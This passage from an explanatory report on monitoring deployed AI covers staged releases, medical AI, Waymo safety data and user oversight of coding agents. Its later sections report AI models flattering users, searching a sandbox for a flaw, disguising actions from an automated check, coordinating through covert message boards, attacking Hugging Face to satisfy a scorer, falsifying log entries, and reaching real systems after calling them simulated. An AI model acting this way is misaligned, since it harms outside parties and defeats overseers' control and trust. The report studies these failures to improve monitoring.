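| A person reviews the flag | 72 (80%) | 72 (60%) |
| The customer confirms a loss | 36 (50%) | 36 (50%) |

The share of deletions that reach the report has fallen from 18% to 9%, but a manager who sees only the last row concludes that nothing has changed.

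Each loss has an ordinary cause. By June, more customers run Marlin on their own servers, so the company's logs cover less of its use. Marlin has started to delete files through short programs that it writes, which the grader detects less often than plain delete commands. The reviewers have time to read 120 flagged sessions a month, which is 80% of the 150 flagged in January but only 60% of the 200 flagged in June. In both months, 40% of the flags are false alarms. Finally, only half of the affected customers reply when staff write to ask whether they lost anything.

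If the team reported the count at every step, it would be more likely to notice. The grader's flags rose by a third but the number of confirmed losses did not, which should lead someone to ask why.

The team could also estimate the losses by planting deletions in test accounts, as it already does with requests for malicious software. If these accounts have normal logging, about 40% of the planted deletions would reach a reviewer in January and 24% in June. Dividing the 72 real cases from each month by these shares gives 180 and 300, which reveals the increase. These estimates cover only the deletions that the company logged. The team can't plant deletions on customers' private servers, so it would still miss 20 in January and 100 in June. If staff plant only plain delete commands, they will also overestimate the share of deletions that the grader catches.

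### Medical AI in hospitals

In an early case, hospital outcomes contradicted a developer's claim. Epic, whose software many American hospitals use for patient records, offered a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021) checked it against about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Given one stay with sepsis and one without, the model assigned the higher risk to the stay with sepsis 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported between 76% and 83%. At the alert threshold the study examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. In 2022 Epic overhauled the model and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it.

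Hospitals that relied on Epic's figures assumed that a result from one group of patients would hold for another. Michigan's researchers could test this because they had both the model's scores and the patients' diagnoses. Few developers seem to plan for such a check. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after release. Some companies may monitor without a plan, and others may not carry out the plan they wrote, so the figure doesn't measure how many actually monitor. Stanford HAI wrote in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) that most radiology AI in use lacks robust performance monitoring.

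*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) explains that hospitals often learn late, or never, whether a model's diagnosis was correct. If a model finds no bleeding in a brain scan and the doctors agree, the patient may go home without any further test that could prove them wrong. Stanford HAI describes a partial solution, the Ensemble Monitoring Model, which estimates how uncertain a radiology model's prediction is. Doctors can then look more closely at doubtful scans straight away. A rise in uncertainty would also alert the hospital that something had changed, before anyone knew the true diagnoses. But a model can be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low, so the hospital still needs to confirm some diagnoses by other means.

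Average accuracy can also hide a decline for some patients. Suppose a model is right for 92% of patients in a majority group and 90% of those in a minority group that makes up a tenth of the total. A year later, the figures are 93% and 81%. Overall accuracy is 91.8% in both years, so a hospital that tracks only the average would miss that the minority group's error rate has nearly doubled, from 10% to 19%.

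Each plan in Stanford Health Care's AI monitoring programme states what staff will measure, when they will review it, who must act if it changes, and what that person should do. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) organises these plans around three concerns. Staff check that the system is running and hasn't been disrupted by changes to other hospital software, that it remains accurate as medical practice changes, and that it still benefits patients and clinicians. They check benefit separately from accuracy because an accurate warning is useless if nobody can act on it.

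The programme covers both predictive models and generative AI, and its results inform decisions to update, modify or withdraw a system. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals with little money may struggle to copy it. They also found that departments disagree about what counts as success. Setting a threshold doesn't settle this disagreement. If a model saves doctors an hour a day but gives nurses more alarms to check, somebody has to decide before the review date whose time matters more.

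### Waymo's crash record

Self-driving cars have one of the most detailed public records of outcomes for any AI system. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
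|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The 95% reduction is based on about 3 serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99% through chance alone, but even 85% would be a large improvement. Deaths alone would be much harder to compare, because Waymo's mileage is just short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum of 275 million miles, which assumes no deaths. Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together, which gives enough expected cases for a comparison.

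The human figures, which Waymo calls its benchmark, come from police reports and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. These adjustments matter because crash rates vary greatly by place. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

Police records miss some events, much as Marlin's logs do. The US road safety agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, whereas Waymo must report every crash in which somebody alleges an injury. Waymo therefore raises the human injury crash rate to account for unreported crashes. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo doesn't correct the human figures for airbags or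 serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call the company's data incomplete. Waymo's description of its method shows how cases could be missed. To match the police data, Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a Waymo stopped abruptly and the two cars behind it hit each other, the comparison would not include that crash. Waymo also has to request police reports to count serious injuries, and it marks a case as "unknown" if the report doesn't arrive before publication. Since the total is only about 3, a few missing cases would change the rate noticeably, though they wouldn't close the gap with 58.

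The choice of human drivers for the benchmark is also open to dispute. It includes drunk and inattentive people, and cars of every age. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver in a new car would want a stricter comparison. Waymo replies that the public data for a comparison with taxis or sober drivers don't exist, because nobody records how many miles they drive. Its comparison shows what would happen if a Waymo replaced average driving in the area, which is more useful for a city's policy than for that passenger. Waymo also can't adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

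A cumulative record is a weak test of the newest software. Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the first 220 million miles, up to the end of March. If its cars had been no safer than human drivers over the next 51 million miles, they would have had about 11 serious crashes in that period, and the total would still have shown a reduction of about 76%. A reader who saw only the total could miss that the advantage had disappeared, so a developer should also report each period or version separately.

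Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. It doesn't base that decision on the crash record, which it uses later to check whether its safety cases are reliable. Waymo did the comparison itself, but it used methods from peer-reviewed papers and published the data, so critics can repeat the calculation with different choices.

### How people supervise coding agents

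Language model developers have begun to publish studies of real use, some of which test assumptions about users. Marlin's team assumed that customers read each change before accepting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides evidence about a similar assumption for Claude Code, a coding assistant that by default asked users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it work without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

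Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concluded that they had moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something went wrong. That is a reasonable reading, but the figures don't show whether users intervened in time. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted Claude more from the start than those who gave up early, so experience may have changed them less than the comparison suggests.

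Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported less reassuring evidence. Users approved 97% of requests for permission. That rate alone doesn't show whether users review requests carefully, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful user would approve them too. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and showed each one a clearly dangerous request. Only about one in seven refused it, and the share fell further in long sessions. An automated check blocked about nine in ten of the same requests.

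The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so customers might be more careful. But the result is strong evidence against relying on human approval as the main protection, and Anthropic made the automated check the default instead for most individual and team accounts. The approval records alone couldn't have shown how well human approval works, because they look the same whether a user reads a request or clicks without looking.

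The February study also found that the longest turns in Claude Code were getting longer, which bears on stability assumptions. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause. Users also seem to have been giving the assistant more ambitious work. A test of 25 minutes of unattended work would therefore have covered less and less of real use, even if the model had stayed the same.

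The trend then partly reversed. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the newcomers, or people returning from holiday projects to ordinary work, may have shortened the longest turns. Developers can therefore mistake a change in a product's user base for a change in how people use it.

### Comparison groups

Suppose customers make 300 complaints about lost files per million sessions in the month before the new Marlin comes out, and 450 in the month after. The new version may have caused the increase, but a popular storage service also changed how it names files that month, which causes errors in both versions. To separate the two causes, the company needs some customers who still have the old version.

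A staged release can provide a comparison group if the company chooses at random who gets the new version first. Suppose complaints rise from 300 before the release to 450 among customers with the new version. In the same month, customers with the old version make 420 complaints, and each version handles a million sessions. Most of the rise must then have another cause. The remaining difference of 30 is about the size that chance usually produces with counts this large, so the new version may not have increased complaints at all. Without the comparison, the team might have withdrawn a version that was no worse than the old one.

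Marlin's plan to start with two thousand volunteers wouldn't provide a fair comparison, because volunteers may be more skilled than other users or bring riskier projects. The company should assign whole organisations to one version or the other, because colleagues share files and a mistake by the new version could damage the work of someone using the old one. If the team wants to check the difference every morning, it needs an anytime-valid test.

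In its analysis of permission requests, Anthropic also examined real sessions, outside the experiment, that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison could mislead because users weren't randomly assigned a setting. They could choose their own, and cautious people may have chosen differently from careless ones.

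Flagging can also distort the comparison between settings. For example, two settings might each have 10,000 sessions, 6 of them harmful. If the safety system flags 100 sessions under the first setting and 250 under the second, including all 6 harmful ones each time, the harmful shares of flagged sessions are 6% and 2.4%, even though the settings are equally dangerous. To compare them properly, Anthropic would need the harmful share of all sessions. Its experiment doesn't have this problem, because every tester saw a dangerous request and the automated check judged the same requests.

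In medicine, deploying a predictive model can change the outcomes used to check its predictions. This is called a performative effect. For example, a model warns of sepsis, a doctor gives antibiotics, and the patient recovers without meeting the definition of sepsis. The record then shows a false alarm, although the warning may have saved the patient's life. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) treats such effects as a causal inference problem. A hospital could calculate every warning but show doctors only a random half. Outcomes among patients whose warnings were hidden would show how often the model was right, and comparing the two groups would show whether the warnings helped.

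The hospital may be reluctant to hide a warning that could save somebody. This objection is strongest once there is good evidence that the warnings work. Before then, the hospital doesn't know whether it is withholding a benefit or sparing patients unnecessary drugs. It can limit the risk by running the comparison for a fixed period and stopping early if one group does clearly worse. A software company faces the same choice when it keeps some customers on an old version. It shouldn't keep anybody on a version with a known security flaw just to preserve the comparison.

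### Private use, open weights and slow harms

Developers see much less when customers build their own products on a model. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code, but for other companies' products it usually sees separate requests to its model and cannot reliably join them into sessions. Anthropic studied nearly a million actions that Claude had requested in such products. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these judgements, and manual checks showed that it sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower than 73%.

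Anthropic also couldn't tell whether an agent that ordered a financial trade was using real money, and it believes that many apparent data thefts were security tests. It may also undercount human review, since a person may check the work in a part of the customer's system that Anthropic never sees. Even a small percentage may be a lot of events, since 0.8% of a sample this size is about 8,000 irreversible actions.

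A developer that releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may receive no records of its use. Users can also train the model further or remove its safeguards. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that such models are harder to monitor and impossible to retract. If Marlin were open-weight, the company could still study public reports, volunteers' logs and copies that hosting companies run. A criminal's use of a private copy is unlikely to appear in any of these sources, so an absence of reported misuse would provide very little evidence that the safeguards worked.

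Some harms are slow, or spread so thinly that no single session looks wrong. Suppose students who rely on Marlin for two years become worse at finding errors in code. Every session might end with a working program and a satisfied student, so a grader that reads one session at a time would find nothing to flag. The students might not notice the decline either. To detect it, a university would have to test students at intervals and compare them with similar students who used Marlin less.

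Incident databases, which collect reports of harm from AI, don't fill this gap well. Each database has its own criteria for inclusion, and participants in the NIST workshops complained that reporting depends heavily on news coverage. A single spectacular failure is therefore more likely to be recorded than a small loss to each of a hundred thousand people.

### Privacy

A company that records more also learns more about people who may not want it to. Marlin's logs could contain customers' passwords, details of unreleased products and private messages, and a therapy chatbot's logs would be even more sensitive. The company may misuse these records, or someone may steal them. Users may also avoid asking for help when they need it if they know that someone may read their conversations. Removing names protects users only partly, because the times and details of an agent's actions can be enough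 to identify its user.

Developers can reduce the intrusion by having a model read the sessions and showing staff only summaries of large groups. Anthropic did this in its February study and excluded any group with too few customers or actions. Another Anthropic study used privacy-preserving analysis on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, far more than a team of researchers could have read.

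This protection makes rare misuse harder to find. If Marlin's company reports only groups of at least 20 customers, it will learn that hundreds of people need help with payment pages, but three criminals who use Marlin to steal passwords won't appear in the summary. Anthropic acknowledges that its analysis leaves out tasks that only a few customers perform. It also couldn't read the underlying sessions to check Claude's labels, so privacy limits how well a developer can measure its grader's errors. As a compromise, a developer could keep the summaries for studying ordinary use and run a separate detector for a short, published list of serious dangers. A few trained staff could then read the sessions it flags, and the company could log each time they do.

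Asking for consent is fairer to users but changes who is in the sample. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions included only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. Banks and hospitals are probably less likely than hobbyists to agree, yet an error in their systems could do more harm.

A company can also keep less information, or keep it for a shorter time. Marlin's team, for instance, needs the commands that Marlin ran to count deletions, but not the contents of the files. Keeping data for less time protects customers, but it also makes slow harms harder to trace. If the company erases its logs after 90 days, nobody there can connect a theft in November with the password that Marlin copied into a public file in March.

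## Limited releases and incident investigations

Monitoring usually reveals a harm after it has begun, so the damage depends on how many people are using the system by then. In a staged release, the developer starts with a small number of users, monitors them closely, and admits more only if the outcomes match its assumptions.

### Staged release as an experiment

Suppose the new Marlin wipes a customer's database once in every 5,000 sessions on average, and each user runs ten sessions a day. The expected damage is:

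databases lost = failure rate × sessions per day × days until the company stops the release

If the company takes two days to notice the problem and withdraw the new version, the damage at each stage of its plan would be:

| Stage | Sessions per day | Databases lost in two days |
|---|---|---|
| 50 engineers | 500 | 0.2 |
| 2,000 volunteers | 20,000 | 8 |
| 300,000 customers | 3,000,000 | 1,200 |

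Eight losses among the volunteers would be enough to show that something was badly wrong. The engineers' stage is even safer, but it may not expose the problem, because they would run only 7,000 sessions in two weeks and there is about a one in four chance that nobody would lose a database. Each stage therefore has to last long enough for a failure to occur, and longer if the harm takes weeks to become visible.

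The company should write its stopping rule before the stage begins, because later somebody will want to meet a launch date. For Marlin, any engineer on duty can pause the release after one confirmed loss of data, without asking permission. Only the head of releases can restart it, after somebody has explained the loss in writing. The rule makes pausing easier than restarting because an unnecessary pause only delays the release by a few days, while a missed failure might lose the company a customer.

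A small release stage tests a product only with the users and conditions it includes. Marlin's engineers, unlike first-year students, keep backups and know what the product does badly. Some failures also appear only at scale, for instance when thousands of copies of a model share the same servers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update anyway.

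OpenAI had assumed that its tests and a user trial would reveal a bad update. The update generally did well on automated tests of behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small group of users who got the update with those of other users, and the small group seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of what is true or good for them, even though its published principles for model behaviour already discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

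The A/B test resembled a staged release, but it relied heavily on users' approval, which flattery tends to increase. A larger trial of the same kind could have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The company then completed the full release in two days, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Some expert testers said before the release that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI decided that the good results outweighed their doubts, and later called this the wrong call. The testers' doubts deserve much weight only if the testers seldom had similar ones about updates that turned out well, even though they look right in hindsight about this one. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the previous year, but it describes the testers' doubts about only this one.

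OpenAI suspects that several changes, including training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, combined to cause the problem. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but those tests did not check the assumption that the changes would still be beneficial together.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night to reduce the harm, and on the Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Four days after starting the withdrawal, it promised to treat problems with deception or personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and considering an optional early trial for users who wanted to give feedback. The announcement came too soon to show that these changes worked.

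### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. OpenAI had assumed that tests designed for shorter tasks would show how the model behaved, and that safeguards could judge its actions one at a time.

Neither assumption held. In one internal test, the model was supposed to post its results only to OpenAI's Slack. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post them on GitHub, so the model spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at the same point. In another case, the model disguised what it was doing so that an automated check would not block it. Each step could look acceptable alone, even though no one would have approved the whole sequence.

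OpenAI paused the model and used these failures to write new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and built a monitor that reads the whole course of a session and can stop it. Staff could also inspect the model's work more easily.

OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It published no rates, so the improvement could be from 20% to 50% or from 60% to 99%. The model also didn't necessarily misbehave in the same way on the second attempt, which makes a comparison based on a few tasks even less certain.

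OpenAI's examples of low severity are also debatable. In one, the model tried to connect to machines that belonged to other employees, without a good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. If OpenAI rated this incident as low severity because nothing happened, the rating reflects luck as well as the model's behaviour.

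OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it reported that it had not seen the model seriously circumvent the safeguards since. It didn't say how many sessions that covered, so nobody outside the company can use the rule of three to calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious circumvention.

Limiting use to staff did not keep all the effects inside the company. A developer can withdraw a model within minutes but may be unable to retract what the model has already published. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

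### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026, the day it found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents, models using tools to complete tasks, could break into software. It ran the test without many of the safeguards it uses in its products, partly to measure the models' full ability. It relied on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

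*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in a test involving tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. A trial with fifty agents might have looked safe, because an agent that leaves a message needs another agent to find it.

Warning signs appeared weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's full technical report, agents began leaving messages for one another in May. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents that were using a shared service as a message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents'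 activity made the service unavailable. Staff repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

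Outcome bias makes the June decision look worse than it may have looked at the time. To judge the responders fairly, an investigator would want to know how many similar alerts they received and how many were harmless. But the test had seemed safe to run partly because the agents were isolated from one another, and the responders had evidence that this isolation had failed. If an assumption log had contained the claim "agents in separate runs cannot communicate", the observation in May would have contradicted it, which would have justified a pause even if nobody had predicted an attack on another company.

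### Comparing the two investigations

Wijk and Cotra, who work for METR, and Greenblatt, a METR contractor from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. The company gave them about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, but it decided which period and questions they would cover. Fortune (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say it began on 26 June, although almost all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later.

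| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to July | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
| Why agents attacked Hugging Face | Mainly to cheat by finding solutions | Mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked |
| Tampering with records | No observed attempt changed the logs that graders or monitors see | About 7% of transcripts contained small falsified entries |
| OpenAI's response to early warnings | Covered, with a further review under way | Outside their remit |
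| OpenAI's planned changes | Covered | Outside their remit |

The disagreement about motive is smaller than it looks. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) also says that most agents already had the right answer. They continued the attack because they thought the scorer would reject an answer they had not found in the intended way. In fact, OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had found it.

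The difference still matters for preventing another incident. Better protection of the answers might be enough if agents only wanted the answers, but if they were trying to satisfy a scorer on a task they could not complete properly, OpenAI also needs to remove such tasks or reward agents for stopping. The evidence supports the second explanation. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

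The findings about tampering are harder to reconcile. The two groups may have meant different things by a changed record, since Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious experiments. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

Their independence had other limits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and they admit that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

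The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. Their report is good evidence that the agents cooperated on a large scale, because that conclusion draws on thousands of messages. Their accounts of what particular agents were thinking are less certain.

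METR has since asked for much deeper access in such investigations. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. They could then investigate why the agents behaved this way, which they could not determine in six days with a selection of transcripts.

OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and began rewarding models for recognising when a task is impossible and stopping. It extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluations that involve tool use, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also clarified who can stop a run and adopted its 30-minute rule for severe alerts.

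OpenAI later tested some of its existing protections on the same benchmark. It reports that adding ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

These results are encouraging, but OpenAI produced them when it already knew what to look for. During its investigation, it adjusted its monitors to catch the behaviour in this incident, and it doesn't say whether the monitoring in its estimate had also been adjusted this way. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them, and in June responders had an alert but let the run continue. The 30-minute rule is meant to address that weakness, and OpenAI could test it by planting alerts and measuring how long staff take to stop a run.

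### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar cases and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had found three incidents. In each, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems while trying to solve a practice exercise. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the unauthorised access.

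An outside partner had built the exercises. Anthropic assumed the exercises had no internet connection, and Claude was told the same in its instructions, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have found it. A fourth incident went undetected for even longer. It happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August, in records that its first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

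Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude appeared to believe the real systems were part of a simulation. In a September reassessment, it said it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now thinks that the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and that they were reckless about the harm they might cause.

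Part of the evidence comes from an experiment that investigators of a plane crash could never run. Anthropic restarted Claude Opus 4.7 from moments in its own transcript and changed one piece of evidence at a time:

| What Anthropic changed | Reruns in which the model acted against the real company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 69% |
| Added a record showing that the company was real | About 67% |
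| Added a notice that access was not permitted | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Added an instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real, so further proof made little difference. Its actions depended on whether it thought it had permission. Mythos 5 kept saying that it was in a simulation, but clearer signs that the systems were real did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. A single explanation for all the incidents would therefore have been wrong, and a fix based on it might have worked for only one of the models.

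The cause in training is less clear. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed practice environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The experiment shows that such training can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that it caused Mythos 5's behaviour. When Anthropic examined its actual training in September, it could not identify a single root cause.

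Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused cybersecurity tests and built a system that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It now asks outside testers to confirm that the sandbox is closed and that each task has a solution. It also asks them to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". A configuration mistake can make the second sentence false, but the instruction would still apply.

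The evidence that these changes work is mixed. Anthropic found that its new blocking system reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents. A separate monitor, which checks records afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. This is a serious weakness in a safeguard against motivated reasoning by models.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true here. They might be more careful with real systems, or they might use the same claim to justify harmful actions there. Anthropic tentatively attributes the improvement to changes in training, so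 the improvement provides little evidence about the new containment measures.

METR agreed to investigate these incidents too, under terms that address some objections to its work at OpenAI. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it to the public. The assumption that the model would be aligned well enough to release failed. In the title of a post on the decision, thezvi wrote that OpenAI pulled the model as "insufficiently aligned".

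Stopping before public release avoids the kind of harm the GPT-4o update caused, but the company then can't find out how often the public would have encountered the problem. As with Marlin's password filter, the company can't tell from the absence of harm whether the precaution was necessary.

The company can still learn from the decision. It can keep a snapshot of the model and test it again when it has better methods, or record what evidence it would have needed to go ahead and apply the same standard to the next model. If the next model passes, staff should check whether its behaviour improved or whether they trained it on the tests the last one failed.

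### What incidents can show about frequency

One incident refutes the claim that a particular failure cannot happen. It is much weaker evidence of how often that failure happens, because investigators start from the failure and then have to decide what to compare it with.

Anthropic's two searches and the simulated exercise produced very different rates. The first search covered about 141,000 records of tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about 4 in 100,000. The later search covered 481 million records of many kinds and found seven runs, or about 1.5 in 100 million. In the simulated exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do serious harm in 80% of attempts.

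All three figures can be accurate because they describe different situations. Most of the 481 million records came from work that offered little opportunity for such an attack, while Anthropic designed the simulation to provoke one. To learn how often a model attacks outsiders when a test is misconfigured, a developer would have to count every misconfigured run, including the ones where the model did nothing wrong.

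The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them. Anthropic searched because OpenAI had disclosed an attack, and OpenAI made its connection only after Hugging Face had disclosed one. A company that reads more of its records will probably report more incidents than a careless competitor with the same problems. If customers and regulators judge companies only by the number of reports, they will punish the company that looked harder.

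### Tests built from past failures

Both companies turned their incidents into tests for future models. OpenAI says that improving the long-running model's results on such tests also made it behave more safely in use, although it gives no figures. The tests are realistic because they use situations that have already caused problems, but a model can learn to pass them without becoming much safer.

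Suppose the old version of Marlin deleted customers' files by writing short programs. The team creates 50 situations that could lead it to do this, and trains the new version until it passes 49. Marlin could get that score by learning to protect customers' files or by learning only to avoid deleting them with short programs. To find out which it learned, the team could test it on a related failure that was kept out of training, such as overwriting files.

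Anthropic did something similar for biased reasoning. Its newest models also did best on a separate test kept out of training, which suggests that their improvement wasn't limited to the details of one incident. Anthropic also builds tests from other companies' incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. This widens the range of failures it tests for, but only to those that somebody has noticed and disclosed. Anthropic acknowledges that its tests did not cover these incidents until after they happened.

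Developers can learn more by testing for conditions that several incidents shared, because they don't have to guess which rule the next model will break. Impossible tasks contributed to the Hugging Face attack, and in the January incident Claude accidentally made its own target unreachable, then tried repeatedly to give up and couldn't. Marlin's team could give it a range of unsolvable tasks and check whether it stops and reports that it can't finish.

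### Duties to report incidents

The disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic were far more detailed than those the law would normally produce. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

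The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to evade the developer's controls counts if it materially increases catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to elicit the deception. An attack that damages only another company's computers might therefore not qualify.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Developers that follow the Code of Practice have between two and 15 days to file the first report, depending on the harm. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

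The time limits for reporting under California's law and the EU's code start when the developer learns of the incident or of its model's part in it. Even if Anthropic's January incident had been reportable, the time limit would not have started until the company found the records in August.

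## Forecasts by experts and developers, and how they were revised

A duty to report incidents applies only after something has gone wrong, but developers also have to prepare for dangers that no model poses yet, because building a safeguard can take longer than training the next model. If Marlin's team needs six months to build a defence against automated hacking, it has to decide in January whether July's model will need one. The team can't tell that from old conversations, so it relies on people's judgement about how fast AI is improving.

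Experts can be poor forecasters. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent geopolitical analysts disagreed fundamentally about the course of the cold war. Tetlock collected forecasts specific enough to check and waited to see whether they came true. According to Harford, the experts were no more accurate than random guessing.

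### Questions that events can settle

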